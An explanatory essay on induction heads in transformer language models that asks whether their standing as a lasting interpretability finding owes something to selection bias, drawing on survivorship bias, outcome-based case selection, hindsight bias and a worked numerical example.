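# Selection bias in the contrast between induction heads and stalled interpretability findings

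## What induction heads are and how they are contrasted with stalled findings

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues patterns already present in the model's input. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, described induction heads in 2021. The heads have since become a stock example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained neural network's internal parts how it arrives at its outputs.

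Part of the appeal of induction heads is that the finding lasted. Later researchers found the same kind of head in other models, measured it, analyzed its parts and proved theorems about it, while critics of the field can list other findings that drew attention and then failed or stalled. The usual explanation for the difference is that induction heads occur in nearly every transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and have a signature that is easy to measure. A less flattering explanation is that researchers may have picked easy cases, left failures out of the count, and explained the success only after the fact.

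### The induction circuit

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. A transformer does this in layers. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. A standard layer has a block of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

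*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced induction heads, separates where an attention head takes information from and what information it moves. The current position supplies a vector called a query, and that position and each earlier one supply a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives. A different set of weights determines what the head moves from those positions. A circuit here is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation, and the induction circuit needs two heads in different layers.

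In the input "plum rail fog kite plum", each word is one token. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "rail" it writes a record into the residual stream that the previous token was "plum", and at "fog" it writes that the previous token was "rail". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "plum" carries the current token, "plum". Its keys come from the previous-token head's records, and the record that matches "plum" is at the position of "rail", so most of the attention goes there. The head then copies the identity of "rail" to the current position and raises the logit of "rail". If "rail" does come next, the same steps lead to "fog", which is why induction heads tend to repeat whole passages.

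If $x_i$ is the token at the current position and $j$ is an earlier position, an induction head's attention score for $j$ contains a term of the form $x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$, where the matrix $W$ gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. A head working alone can compare only the tokens at $i$ and $j$, so it needs a head in an earlier layer to bring in the token at $j-1$. Induction heads therefore do not form in ordinary one-layer models.

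Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of a small two-layer model without MLP blocks. When they then fed the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, its attention fell where they had predicted. Their account does not cover every induction head. There is evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, also produces the behaviour in another way, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head attends one place further along. Two models can therefore show the same behaviour with slightly different circuits, which matters for any claim that one mechanism is present in every model.

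### Measuring the heads and what they explain

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the idea to larger models. Weights are much harder to read there, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test strict because ordinary regularities of language cannot help. The induction score, or prefix-matching score, is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the earlier copy.

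The scores form a continuum with a clear group at the top. Heads with similar prefix-matching scores can do rather different work. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copies text verbatim scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helps translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

Induction heads became important, though, because of a claim about in-context learning, which is a model's improvement from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers measure this either by putting a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and testing accuracy on the next one (few-shot learning), or by measuring how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Olsson and colleagues used the second method. Their score is the loss (the penalty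 for a poor prediction) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap between the two positions grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Induction heads appeared during the same period. Oddly, the gap then stayed near 0.4 whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters, so it reflects little of what makes large models better than small ones at few-shot tasks.

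Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
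| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal entries rest mainly on ablation, in which the researchers removed heads one at a time and measured what the model lost. They did this only for small models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. A change of architecture that made induction heads easier to form gave further support, again mostly at small scale. For the large models, the evidence was the coincidence in time, seen through 14 or 15 saved snapshots per model, plus some worked examples and an argument from analogy. The researchers themselves raised the most awkward alternative, which is that the model may learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads are one of several results. The bottom right cell of the table, which people tend to remember as the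 finding, therefore had the weakest support.

### What counts as cumulative and what counts as stalled

"Cumulative" and "stalled" are not standard terms in interpretability, and if they are left vague, almost any evidence would fit the contrast between them. A finding is cumulative if later studies reuse, extend or correct it, so that knowledge of the same mechanism grows. Meeting this definition requires a specific later study that established something new about the mechanism, not just one that cites the finding in its introduction.

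A finding has stalled if it drew interest and researchers later refuted it, narrowed it or left it without follow-up. Classifying a finding as stalled requires evidence of early interest, such as attempts to replicate or reuse the result. It also requires a stated period in which follow-up should have appeared, since a six-month-old paper has not had time to stall. The definitions overlap when a correction adds to knowledge but also narrows the original claim. In such cases, the finding counts as stalled only if work on the mechanism did not continue afterwards.

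As a mechanism, the induction head easily meets the test for cumulative findings. The 2022 paper included checks by outside researchers. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the result with removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. Including matches on two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75 per cent, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads, mostly in the middle and later layers.

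Theorists then studied the circuit in a controlled setting, using Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), earlier analyses by Bietti, Edelman, Nichani and others assumed that attention goes entirely to exact matches. Under that assumption, the circuit counts which tokens followed the present context earlier in the sequence and predicts each in proportion to its count. Such n-gram counting works badly when the exact context is rare, so classical language models smoothed their counts by mixing in evidence from shorter contexts or by adding a small constant to every count.

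D'Angelo and colleagues proved that an induction circuit can smooth as well. They specified the weights of a two-layer transformer in which $k$ heads in the first layer each copy the token at one fixed distance back, and a single head in the second layer compares the present context with every earlier one. Let $M$ be the set of places where two contexts agree, $N_M$ the number of earlier contexts that agree in exactly those places, and $N_M(m)$ the number of these that token $m$ followed. With one strength $\beta$ for all places and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the predicted probability of $m$ is

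$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta |M|}\, N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta |M|}\, N_M}.$$

If $k=2$ and $\beta=2$, an earlier context that matches in both places has a weight of about 55, one that matches in only one place has a weight of about 7, and one that matches in neither has a weight of 1. As $\beta$ grows, only exact matches matter and the formula goes back to plain counting. The $\kappa$ terms are present only if the input starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, which receives a fixed weight whatever the text contains and acts as the constant added to every count.

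The proof concerns what the circuit can do with weights set by hand. To test whether training produces the same circuit, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, including one of standard design, on chains with $k=2$ and a vocabulary of five tokens, and found the predicted attention patterns. These models are far simpler than commercial language models, but the work clearly builds on earlier findings. The single previous-token head described in 2021 is now one of $k$ copying heads, and partial matches, which the first accounts treated loosely, now have an exact weight.

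The larger claim, that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models, is more contested. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes a continuing debate about how far induction heads contribute directly to in-context learning. On the definitions above, the mechanism is cumulative, but the larger claim might still end up as narrowed. Counting "induction heads" as one success therefore requires choosing which of these claims to count.

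### The explanations on offer

The most obvious explanation for the contrast is that induction heads occur in many different models, so researchers studying a new model can build on earlier work. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that induction heads formed in all the ordinary ones with more than one layer. These models varied widely in size but little in most other respects. They all came from one company, each was trained only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Replications outside the company broaden the sample somewhat.

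A sharp signature would also help researchers agree on whether they are looking at the same thing. "Sharp signature" covers two facts that need not occur together. The random-token test easily separates induction heads from most other heads, and the heads form abruptly in training, at a point where the loss curve has a visible bump. Both are clearer in small models. In the full-scale models, the distribution of scores was less sharp, and above 16 layers a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they don't meet the definition.

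Trott, a cognitive scientist, adds two criteria for a good candidate mechanism. The first is that its function is closely tied to tokens, the units the model operates on, and to predicting the next token, the objective that training rewards. Induction heads fit because looking up what followed a token last time is an obvious way to guess what follows it now, and nobody had to define that function in terms of abstract human concepts. The second is that the mechanism could also work at a more abstract level. A head that matches exact tokens might also match tokens of a similar type, and so connect a microscopic part of the model with behaviour that people care about.

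These criteria are sensible, but Trott derived them from the relative success of induction heads, so that success cannot also be used to test them. He also asked which findings carry over from one model to another, not which lead to further work, and a mechanism could recur in every model without leading to any.

### The sceptical question

All of these explanations may be true of induction heads and still fail to explain the contrast. To explain it, the properties would have to be rarer among stalled findings, and checking this requires a set of findings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

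Selection bias may begin with the choice of what to study. Phenomena that are common and easy to measure are attractive starting points, and if researchers mostly start from them, most of their successes and most of their failures will be clean findings, whatever the real cause of success. Some of these failures may go uncounted, because a mechanism that looked clean but led nowhere may never have been published, or may have appeared in one paper and received little attention afterward. Leaving out such cases makes clean findings seem to succeed more often than they do.

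The reasons given for why induction heads lasted also came after it was known that they had. Ubiquity, sharpness and closeness to tokens are matters of degree, so someone has to judge whether a finding had them. People who already know the outcome will tend to see a finding that lasted as clean and one that stalled as messy, even if the discoverers of the stalled finding had good reason at the time to call it universal and sharp.

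## How selection can create or exaggerate the contrast

Cases can drop out at six points before anyone compares induction heads with findings that stalled. Researchers choose a phenomenon, choose a model to study it in, continue or give up, and publish or don't. Other researchers then follow up on the result or ignore it, and whoever draws the contrast picks the examples. Some of these losses can make clean findings (those common across models and easy to measure) seem different from messy ones even if they aren't, while others don't distort the comparison.

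### Where cases drop out

Researchers could try to explain many language model behaviors, such as continuing repeated text or keeping up the tone of a letter. Repetition is easy to test because the experimenter knows which token should come next, but tone is harder to test. If researchers therefore study repetition and not tone, the record will show no failed attempt to explain tone.

The choice of model can also create or exaggerate the contrast. Olsson and colleagues could remove heads one at a time only in small models, so this test would have missed any mechanism that forms only in large ones. A mechanism may also look clean because researchers studied it in a model with few other mechanisms.

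Abandoned projects leave the least evidence. A team may spend two months on an attention head, find nothing coherent in what it does and move on, and nobody outside the team will count that head as a failure. Other projects reach a negative result, but the team never writes it up or reviewers reject it. Only an audit of the published record can begin to measure how many of these results are missing.

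Follow-up is an unusual stage of selection because it is part of the outcome, since even a sound result counts as stalled if nobody returns to it. If researchers return more often to clean mechanisms because they are easier to test, then cleanness does help findings accumulate, but the messy findings may have been just as true.

Researchers usually choose a phenomenon and a model before anyone knows the outcome, so those choices cannot depend on it directly. Later choices, starting with the decision to abandon a line of work, are reactions to results. The person who draws the contrast chooses last, knowing how everything turned out.

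### Failures that nobody sees

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be seen. Investment funds are a good place to study it because researchers can recover the records of many closed funds. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds between 1962 and 1995, 725 of which had disappeared by the end. The vanished funds had earned about 4 per cent a year less than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average fund's apparent annual performance by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to disappear after several bad years, so more of the poor performers drop out of a longer sample.

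Selection can inflate an average without biasing a comparison. Carhart and colleagues point out that leaving out defunct funds distorts the relation between a trait and performance only if the trait is related to the bias, as fees were. In the full data, an extra percentage point of expenses was associated with roughly one point less in annual return. Among funds that survived a further five years, the difference was less than half a point. Expensive funds disappeared more often, so those that remained were disproportionately the ones that had done well, and this selection hid most of the effect.

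Selection can also make a useless trait look valuable, as Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose that half of all bold projects do brilliantly and half fail completely, while every cautious project does moderately well, so that the averages are equal. Once the failures disappear, only the brilliant bold projects remain, and boldness looks like the better policy. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, traces the idea to a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over sceptics. Denrell noticed that a founder also needs both qualities to fail spectacularly.

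In interpretability, a sweeping claim about a mechanism, such as that it accounts for most in-context learning, might be the equivalent of a bold project. If people soon forget the sweeping claims that fail, the ones they remember will make ambition look like a cause of success.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

Selection on the outcome can occur even if every failure is on record, because the researcher may not look at the failures. The political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised her own field for this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). She wrote that scholars of economic development often studied a handful of fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labour during their fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow.

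Geddes scored labour repression in a much wider set of developing countries, from 1 (free unions and reasonably frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under official control, no effective right to strike, or very severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in national product per head between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones.

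In East Asia alone, however, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation. A specialist in the region would not have picked these countries for their growth, but East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 1.0 per cent in Africa and 2.2 per cent in Latin America, so picking by region came close to picking by outcome. Anyone who collects interpretability findings from textbooks, review articles or lists of highly cited papers runs the same risk, because these sources are more likely to include findings that lasted.

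The contrast between induction heads and stalled findings at least includes failures. Geddes discusses a study with a similar design, Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military threats from abroad. At some steps of her argument, Skocpol also included a few countries that had no revolution. Geddes calls this a step in the right direction, though weaker than a random sample, and notes that Skocpol had no contrasting cases for the link between foreign threats and revolution.

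Geddes tested that link on Latin American countries that met Skocpol's other conditions. She found seven serious defeats in war with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions with no such defeat before them, and one case that fit, Bolivia in 1952. She did not consider this a decisive refutation, because her cases were not a random sample either. Still, a few failures picked to illustrate an argument may not test its most doubtful step.

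The date of a judgement can also introduce selection. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two years of 5 and 10 per cent inflation, and suggested that competing groups eventually learn that pushing up prices is futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. A list of stalled interpretability findings similarly has an end date, and work on some of them may resume later.

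### Labels applied after the outcome

Hindsight labelling means deciding whether a finding was clean after learning whether it succeeded. The classic evidence on how outcomes affect judgement comes from experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Others read the same account with an extra sentence saying that one of the four had happened, whether or not it was true.

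Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across all the events, students rated an outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely when they had been told it happened, and the difference was in the same direction in all 24 comparisons.

Another part of the experiment matters more for labels. The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of subjects, its average rating was 4.28 with no reported outcome, 5.78 after a reported British victory and 4.11 after a reported Gurkha victory. Knowing the outcome changed which features of the situation looked important. Similarly, a sharp test score may stand out in a finding that lasted, while minor exceptions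 may stand out in one that stalled.

Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to guess how students without that knowledge had answered. The average shifts were still 9.2 and 8.7 points. Readers today face much the same task when they judge how clean a stalled finding looked to its discoverers.

Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 study and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In an experiment described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61 per cent under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent under foresight instructions. But people who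 began with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59 to 49 per cent when the experimenters then asked for a foresight judgement. Unlike Fischhoff's students, they could apparently set the outcome aside.

It is also unclear how strongly hindsight affects researchers' views of their own work. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research, fixing their questions and analysis before seeing the results. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the presenters later said their results were (correlation −0.01). This is evidence against a strong hindsight bias that preregistration removes, though both groups could have been equally biased. It is reasonable to suspect that hindsight labelling contributes to the contrast in interpretability, but this needs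 separate evidence.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show which kinds of selection matter. Suppose researchers could study 1,000 phenomena, of which 100 are clean. They prefer clean phenomena and pursue 50 of them, along with 45 of the 900 messy ones. Cleanness does not affect what happens next, so 20 per cent of the pursued cases in each group become cumulative, which gives 10 clean successes and 9 messy ones.

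Clean phenomena are then 10 per cent of the population but 53 per cent of what researchers study and 53 per cent of the successes. Of all phenomena, studied or not, 10 per cent of the clean ones and 1 per cent of the messy ones became cumulative. This tenfold gap comes entirely from what researchers chose to pursue, because clean and messy phenomena had equal chances of success once work on them had started. An observer who knew only that clean phenomena are rare and that most successes are clean might still conclude that cleanness leads to success, and the rates for the whole population would seem to confirm this.

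Now suppose that every success is visible but only a quarter of the stalled cases are. That leaves 10 of the 40 stalled clean cases and 9 of the 36 stalled messy cases visible, so both success rates appear to be 50 per cent. They are badly inflated but still equal. If someone later relabels half of the visible stalled clean cases as messy, the success rate becomes 67 per cent for clean cases and 39 per cent for messy ones, even though the true rates are equal.

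| What the observer sees | Clean: cumulative, stalled | Clean success rate | Messy: cumulative, stalled | Messy success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case that researchers pursued | 10, 40 | 20% | 9, 36 | 20% |
| A quarter of stalled cases in each group | 10, 10 | 50% | 9, 9 | 50% |
| The same, after relabelling 5 stalled clean cases as messy | 10, 5 | 67% | 9, 14 | 39% |
| A quarter of stalled clean cases and half of stalled messy ones, with no relabelling | 10, 10 | 50% | 9, 18 | 33% |

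As the bottom row shows, unequal visibility can also produce a gap without any relabelling. The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate with odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds ratio (OR) is the odds for clean cases divided by the odds for messy ones, so a value of 1 means no difference. If $v$ is the share of a group that stays visible, with $+$ for cumulative and $-$ for stalled cases, then

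$$\text{OR}_{\text{visible}} = \text{OR}_{\text{true}} \times \frac{v_{\text{clean},+}\,/\,v_{\text{clean},-}}{v_{\text{messy},+}\,/\,v_{\text{messy},-}}.$$

If a quarter of the stalled cases are visible in each group, the fraction is 4/4 and the odds ratio does not change. If half of the stalled messy cases are visible instead, the fraction is 4/2, so clean findings appear to have twice the odds of success. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (2025) shows more generally that, under its model of selection, the odds ratio changes only if the trait and the outcome interact. They interact when the outcome affects inclusion more strongly at some values of the trait than at others.

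If successes are equally visible in both groups, and so are failures, selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged but can still change the gap in percentage points. If the true success rates were 30 and 10 per cent, and three quarters of the failures in each group were missing from the record, the apparent rates would be 63 and 31 per cent. Selection would have exaggerated a real gap of 20 points to 32.

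Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) distinguishes unrepresentative samples, which mainly limit how far the results generalize, from samples whose membership depends on both the supposed cause and the outcome, or on things correlated with them. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (2026) explains that the second kind of selection can create an association where none exists.

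A preference for clean phenomena therefore does not by itself bias a comparison of clean findings with messy ones. It could do so if researchers also judged a project's prospects before starting and took up a messy phenomenon only when it looked unusually promising. The messy phenomena they pursued would then do better than messy phenomena in general, and the comparison would understate how useful cleanness is.

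It is hard to say in advance whether failed clean tests or failed messy projects would be more visible. A clean test may quickly give a negative result, so the team drops the project without reporting it, while a messy project may produce enough ambiguous results for a paper that critics later dispute. That would bias the comparison in favour of clean findings, as in the bottom row of the table. But a clear negative result is also easier to write up than an ambiguous one, which would have the opposite effect.

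### One success and many explanations

The choice of examples can make a comparison misleading even when the record is complete. Using the invented data, one writer could compare one of the 10 clean successes with three of the 36 messy failures, while another could compare one of the 9 messy successes with three of the 40 clean failures. Both would accurately describe cases from the record, but their readers would reach opposite conclusions about whether cleanness helps.

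A single success is also hard to explain. According to Krakovsky, Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Failed executives do too, so brushing can't explain the success. The success of induction heads is harder to explain because they differ from many other findings in several ways at once. They are ubiquitous, easy to test for and close to tokens, and they form abruptly. They also became known early in the field's history, came from a company able to train dozens of models for a single study, work in networks small enough to analyze by hand, can be described in one sentence, and arrived with a claim about in-context learning that mattered to people with no interest in attention heads.

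That makes nine properties, with 511 possible combinations, from each one alone to all nine together. Any of these combinations could be what made the finding last. A success with all nine properties and a failure with none are consistent with every combination, so even a striking contrast between them reveals almost nothing about which properties mattered.

Near misses are more informative. If a mechanism lacked only a sharp test and still led to years of work, the test would not be essential, and if one stalled despite having all nine properties, those properties would not be enough. Two findings with identical properties may also have different outcomes by luck, because a student changes topic or a popular tool includes one of them. In the invented example, one clean phenomenon in five succeeded, although it had the same properties as the other four.

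Selection bias matters even if the aim is only to explain induction heads, without any general theory of which findings last. The political scientists Collier and Mahoney argued in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that case-study researchers have to worry about it even if they do not care whether their conclusions generalize. If induction heads lasted because of their sharp signature, they would probably not have lasted without it, and evidence for that has to come from findings that lacked one.

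### The case for starting with clean phenomena

It is still reasonable to study clean phenomena first, because a young science has few reliable methods and needs cases in which an error would show. Elhage and colleagues could check their account of the induction circuit against a model's behaviour. If they had begun with a head whose function nobody could define, a wrong account might have looked as good as a right one. Clean cases also give later researchers something definite to correct, as D'Angelo and colleagues did with partial matches. If a field sampled its phenomena at random, its record might be unbiased but consist mostly of failures that nobody could interpret.

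Geddes herself defends studies of cases picked by outcome as a source of ideas. She considers them ideal for finding out in detail how something came about, and thinks they suggest plausible causes, which researchers must then test on different cases. Her own data also did not prove that repression has no effect on growth, since she had compared only two variables and controlling for others might have revealed an effect.

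Selection can also coexist with a real effect, as it did in financial economists' debate over whether funds with good past results go on to do well. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, used numerical examples to show that restricting a sample to survivors can make returns look predictable, strongly enough to account for the evidence then available. This was a serious objection, but settling the question required data on the missing funds. When Carhart and colleagues included those funds, performance persisted more strongly than among the survivors alone, so selection had been weakening the evidence for a real effect in their data.

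Anyone who explains the interpretability contrast by selection therefore has to show that the selection was strong enough. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* (2025) reports simulations of a puzzling association in prostate cancer, in which selection caused substantial distortion only when three separate effects were all strong.

In the worked example, relabelling made the odds of success about three times as high for clean findings as for messy ones. Unequal visibility could produce the same gap without relabelling only if stalled messy findings were about three times as visible as stalled clean ones. If the real difference in visibility were smaller, something else would have to explain the rest of the gap, and cleanness could be part of that explanation.

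## Documents showing how researchers chose what to study

The sceptical account of induction heads claims, in part, that researchers chose to study them because they already knew the heads were clean. If so, their papers should show some sign of it. Papers are imperfect evidence, because researchers arrange their work in a readable order and leave much out, but the papers on induction heads give reasons for several of the researchers' choices.

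### The discovery

Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse engineer transformers in general and chose their models for simplicity. They studied models with zero, one and then two attention layers, all without MLP blocks. (GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers.) They wrote that attention heads alone allow a more elegant treatment, but also that they had much less success with MLP layers and focused on attention heads because these gave early results.

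That last reason is a mild case of selection by outcome. The team set aside MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, after its early attempts to study them went badly. This failure is known only because the researchers reported it, as a major weakness of their work. In a February 2023 update, Chris Olah, who led the project, wrote that they were relieved when another group also found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron performs several unrelated roles. Apparently they had wondered whether only they were having this difficulty, and a team with that doubt might easily not publish.

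None of this singled out induction. To understand the two-layer model, the researchers needed to know which heads in the first layer feed into which heads in the second, so they calculated a score for every pair. If $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is the matrix through which a first-layer head writes its output and $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ the matrix with which a second-layer head compares queries and keys, the score for how far the second head's keys depend on the first head is

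$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value that random matrices would give. Only one first-layer head stood out, and it attended mainly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads read from it. In the paper's order of events, the researchers next looked at what those heads attended to in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and saw them looking back to earlier copies of the token that was about to come. The repeated random tokens came last, as probably the hardest test of the idea.

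By the paper's account, Elhage and colleagues discovered induction through their analysis. They chose a model that they expected to be clean, but they could not have chosen induction for its cleanness because they had not yet described it. The actual events may have been less orderly, since the team also drew on experiments with larger models that the paper does not present in order. The two-layer model may also have been a tidy example, as the researchers wrote that such models often, but not always, have this simple structure.

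They also worried that their evidence was circular, because they had picked the heads for a high composition score and then tested the theory partly on the same composition. They answered that a high score shows only that two heads interact strongly. The theory also required the interaction to favour matching tokens. This shows up as positive eigenvalues, which the heads had to an extreme degree.

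A more awkward problem emerged after publication. The team's software had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order when calculating the scores for the diagram of interacting heads. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the norm. The software had accidentally measured how much a head's query uses the part of the residual stream that the first-layer head writes to, which induction heads require. The faulty score was high for induction heads and filtered out other interactions.

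The corrected diagram still showed the link with the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram looked simpler partly because the faulty score happened to favour induction. If the team had also used that score in its search, it would have found induction heads more easily than other combinations of heads.

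### The decision to continue

By the time of the 2022 paper, the researchers knew that induction heads were tractable. Olsson and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for asking whether the heads drive in-context learning, writing that "we can understand them and so have a path to understanding in-context learning". The paper's contribution statement shows that this project, too, began in a small model. Olah noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer transformer, asked which predictions changed most across it, and made the connection to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then ran most of the research, including many rounds of experiments that the paper leaves out.

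The sceptic's charge that researchers pursued a phenomenon they already knew to be clean is largely right about the follow-up work on induction heads, but not about their discovery. Trott later made a similar choice when he compared previous-token heads, a familiar component, across models. These choices support the sceptic less than they may seem to, because cleanness did help later work build on the finding, as the usual explanation claims. But in-context learning was also an important subject in its own right, which complicates that explanation.

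### Two definitions of an induction head

Olsson and colleagues later admitted that the first paper had been a bit vague about what an induction head was. They had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had used the name for any head in the cluster. In 2022 they replaced this usage with the random-token test and treated the mechanism as something to establish separately. To check the test, they averaged each head's scores over ten examples and compared them with quantities calculated from the weights. The scores and the quantities agreed well in small models.

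Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months on interpretability research at Redwood Research, argues in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that people often conflate the two definitions. Writers typically explain the two-head circuit from the 2021 paper, then add that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. But the second statement is about heads that researchers identified by their behaviour, in models where nobody had worked out the circuit. Variengien accepts that the original papers do not make this mistake. He adds that the two-head circuit is only the simplest way to build an induction head. Even in two-layer models the heads use many other paths, and he did not know whether the standard description was mostly right or covered only a small part of what they do.

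His further objection to the random-token test is that a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may perform induction when repetition is the only pattern left. For example, in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects, two heads labelled as induction heads and two with a different job all score in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying.

The test can also miss heads that use context in other ways. A commenter on the post described an experiment on GPT-2 Small in which researchers replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on the distant text but scored low on the induction test, and it was unclear what they were doing.

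The definition of an induction head accounts for some of the contrast with stalled findings, because it partly explains why these heads are easy to detect. If a head counts as an induction head because it does well on a test, the test will always detect induction heads. But the definition did not guarantee that a distinct group of heads would score far above the others, that heads good at prefix matching would usually be good at copying too, or that removing induction heads from small models would damage in-context learning.

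A behavioural test for induction heads counts every head that passes, including any that use GPT-2's alternative circuit, so it can overstate how common a single mechanism is. Their wide presence was still a real finding, because some models, such as those with one layer, can have no induction heads under this definition.

A fair comparison would give stalled findings the same follow-up work. A team that had found a head that seems to track the subject of a sentence could also have written a test on artificial text, defined the type of head by that test, and searched dozens of models for it. The finding might then have looked sharper and more common than it did at first. Researchers are unlikely to do this work for a finding they have given up on, so a finding's sharpness can result from follow-up as well as prompt it. For induction heads, the sharpness seems to have come first, since Elhage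 and colleagues had already used repeated random tokens as a test in 2021, and the later paper turned that test into a definition.

### Starting from a task

Many later studies began with a behaviour and then looked for the circuit behind it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it and a measure of success. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Then they overwrite the signals between components one at a time and discard the connections that make little difference.

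Conmy and colleagues write that researchers most commonly choose clearly defined behaviours because the circuit will be easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague behaviour. They add that explaining everything a language model does is not currently feasible. In one clearly defined behaviour, GPT-2 Small assigns more probability to two-digit numbers above 17 after prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and right answers are easy to define. Researchers make this explicit choice of a clean behaviour before anyone has looked inside the model.

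Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step, so a person still has to choose the behaviour. It works back from the model's output, replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a prompt that lacks the pattern, and deletes the connection if the replacement changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. For the task with years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

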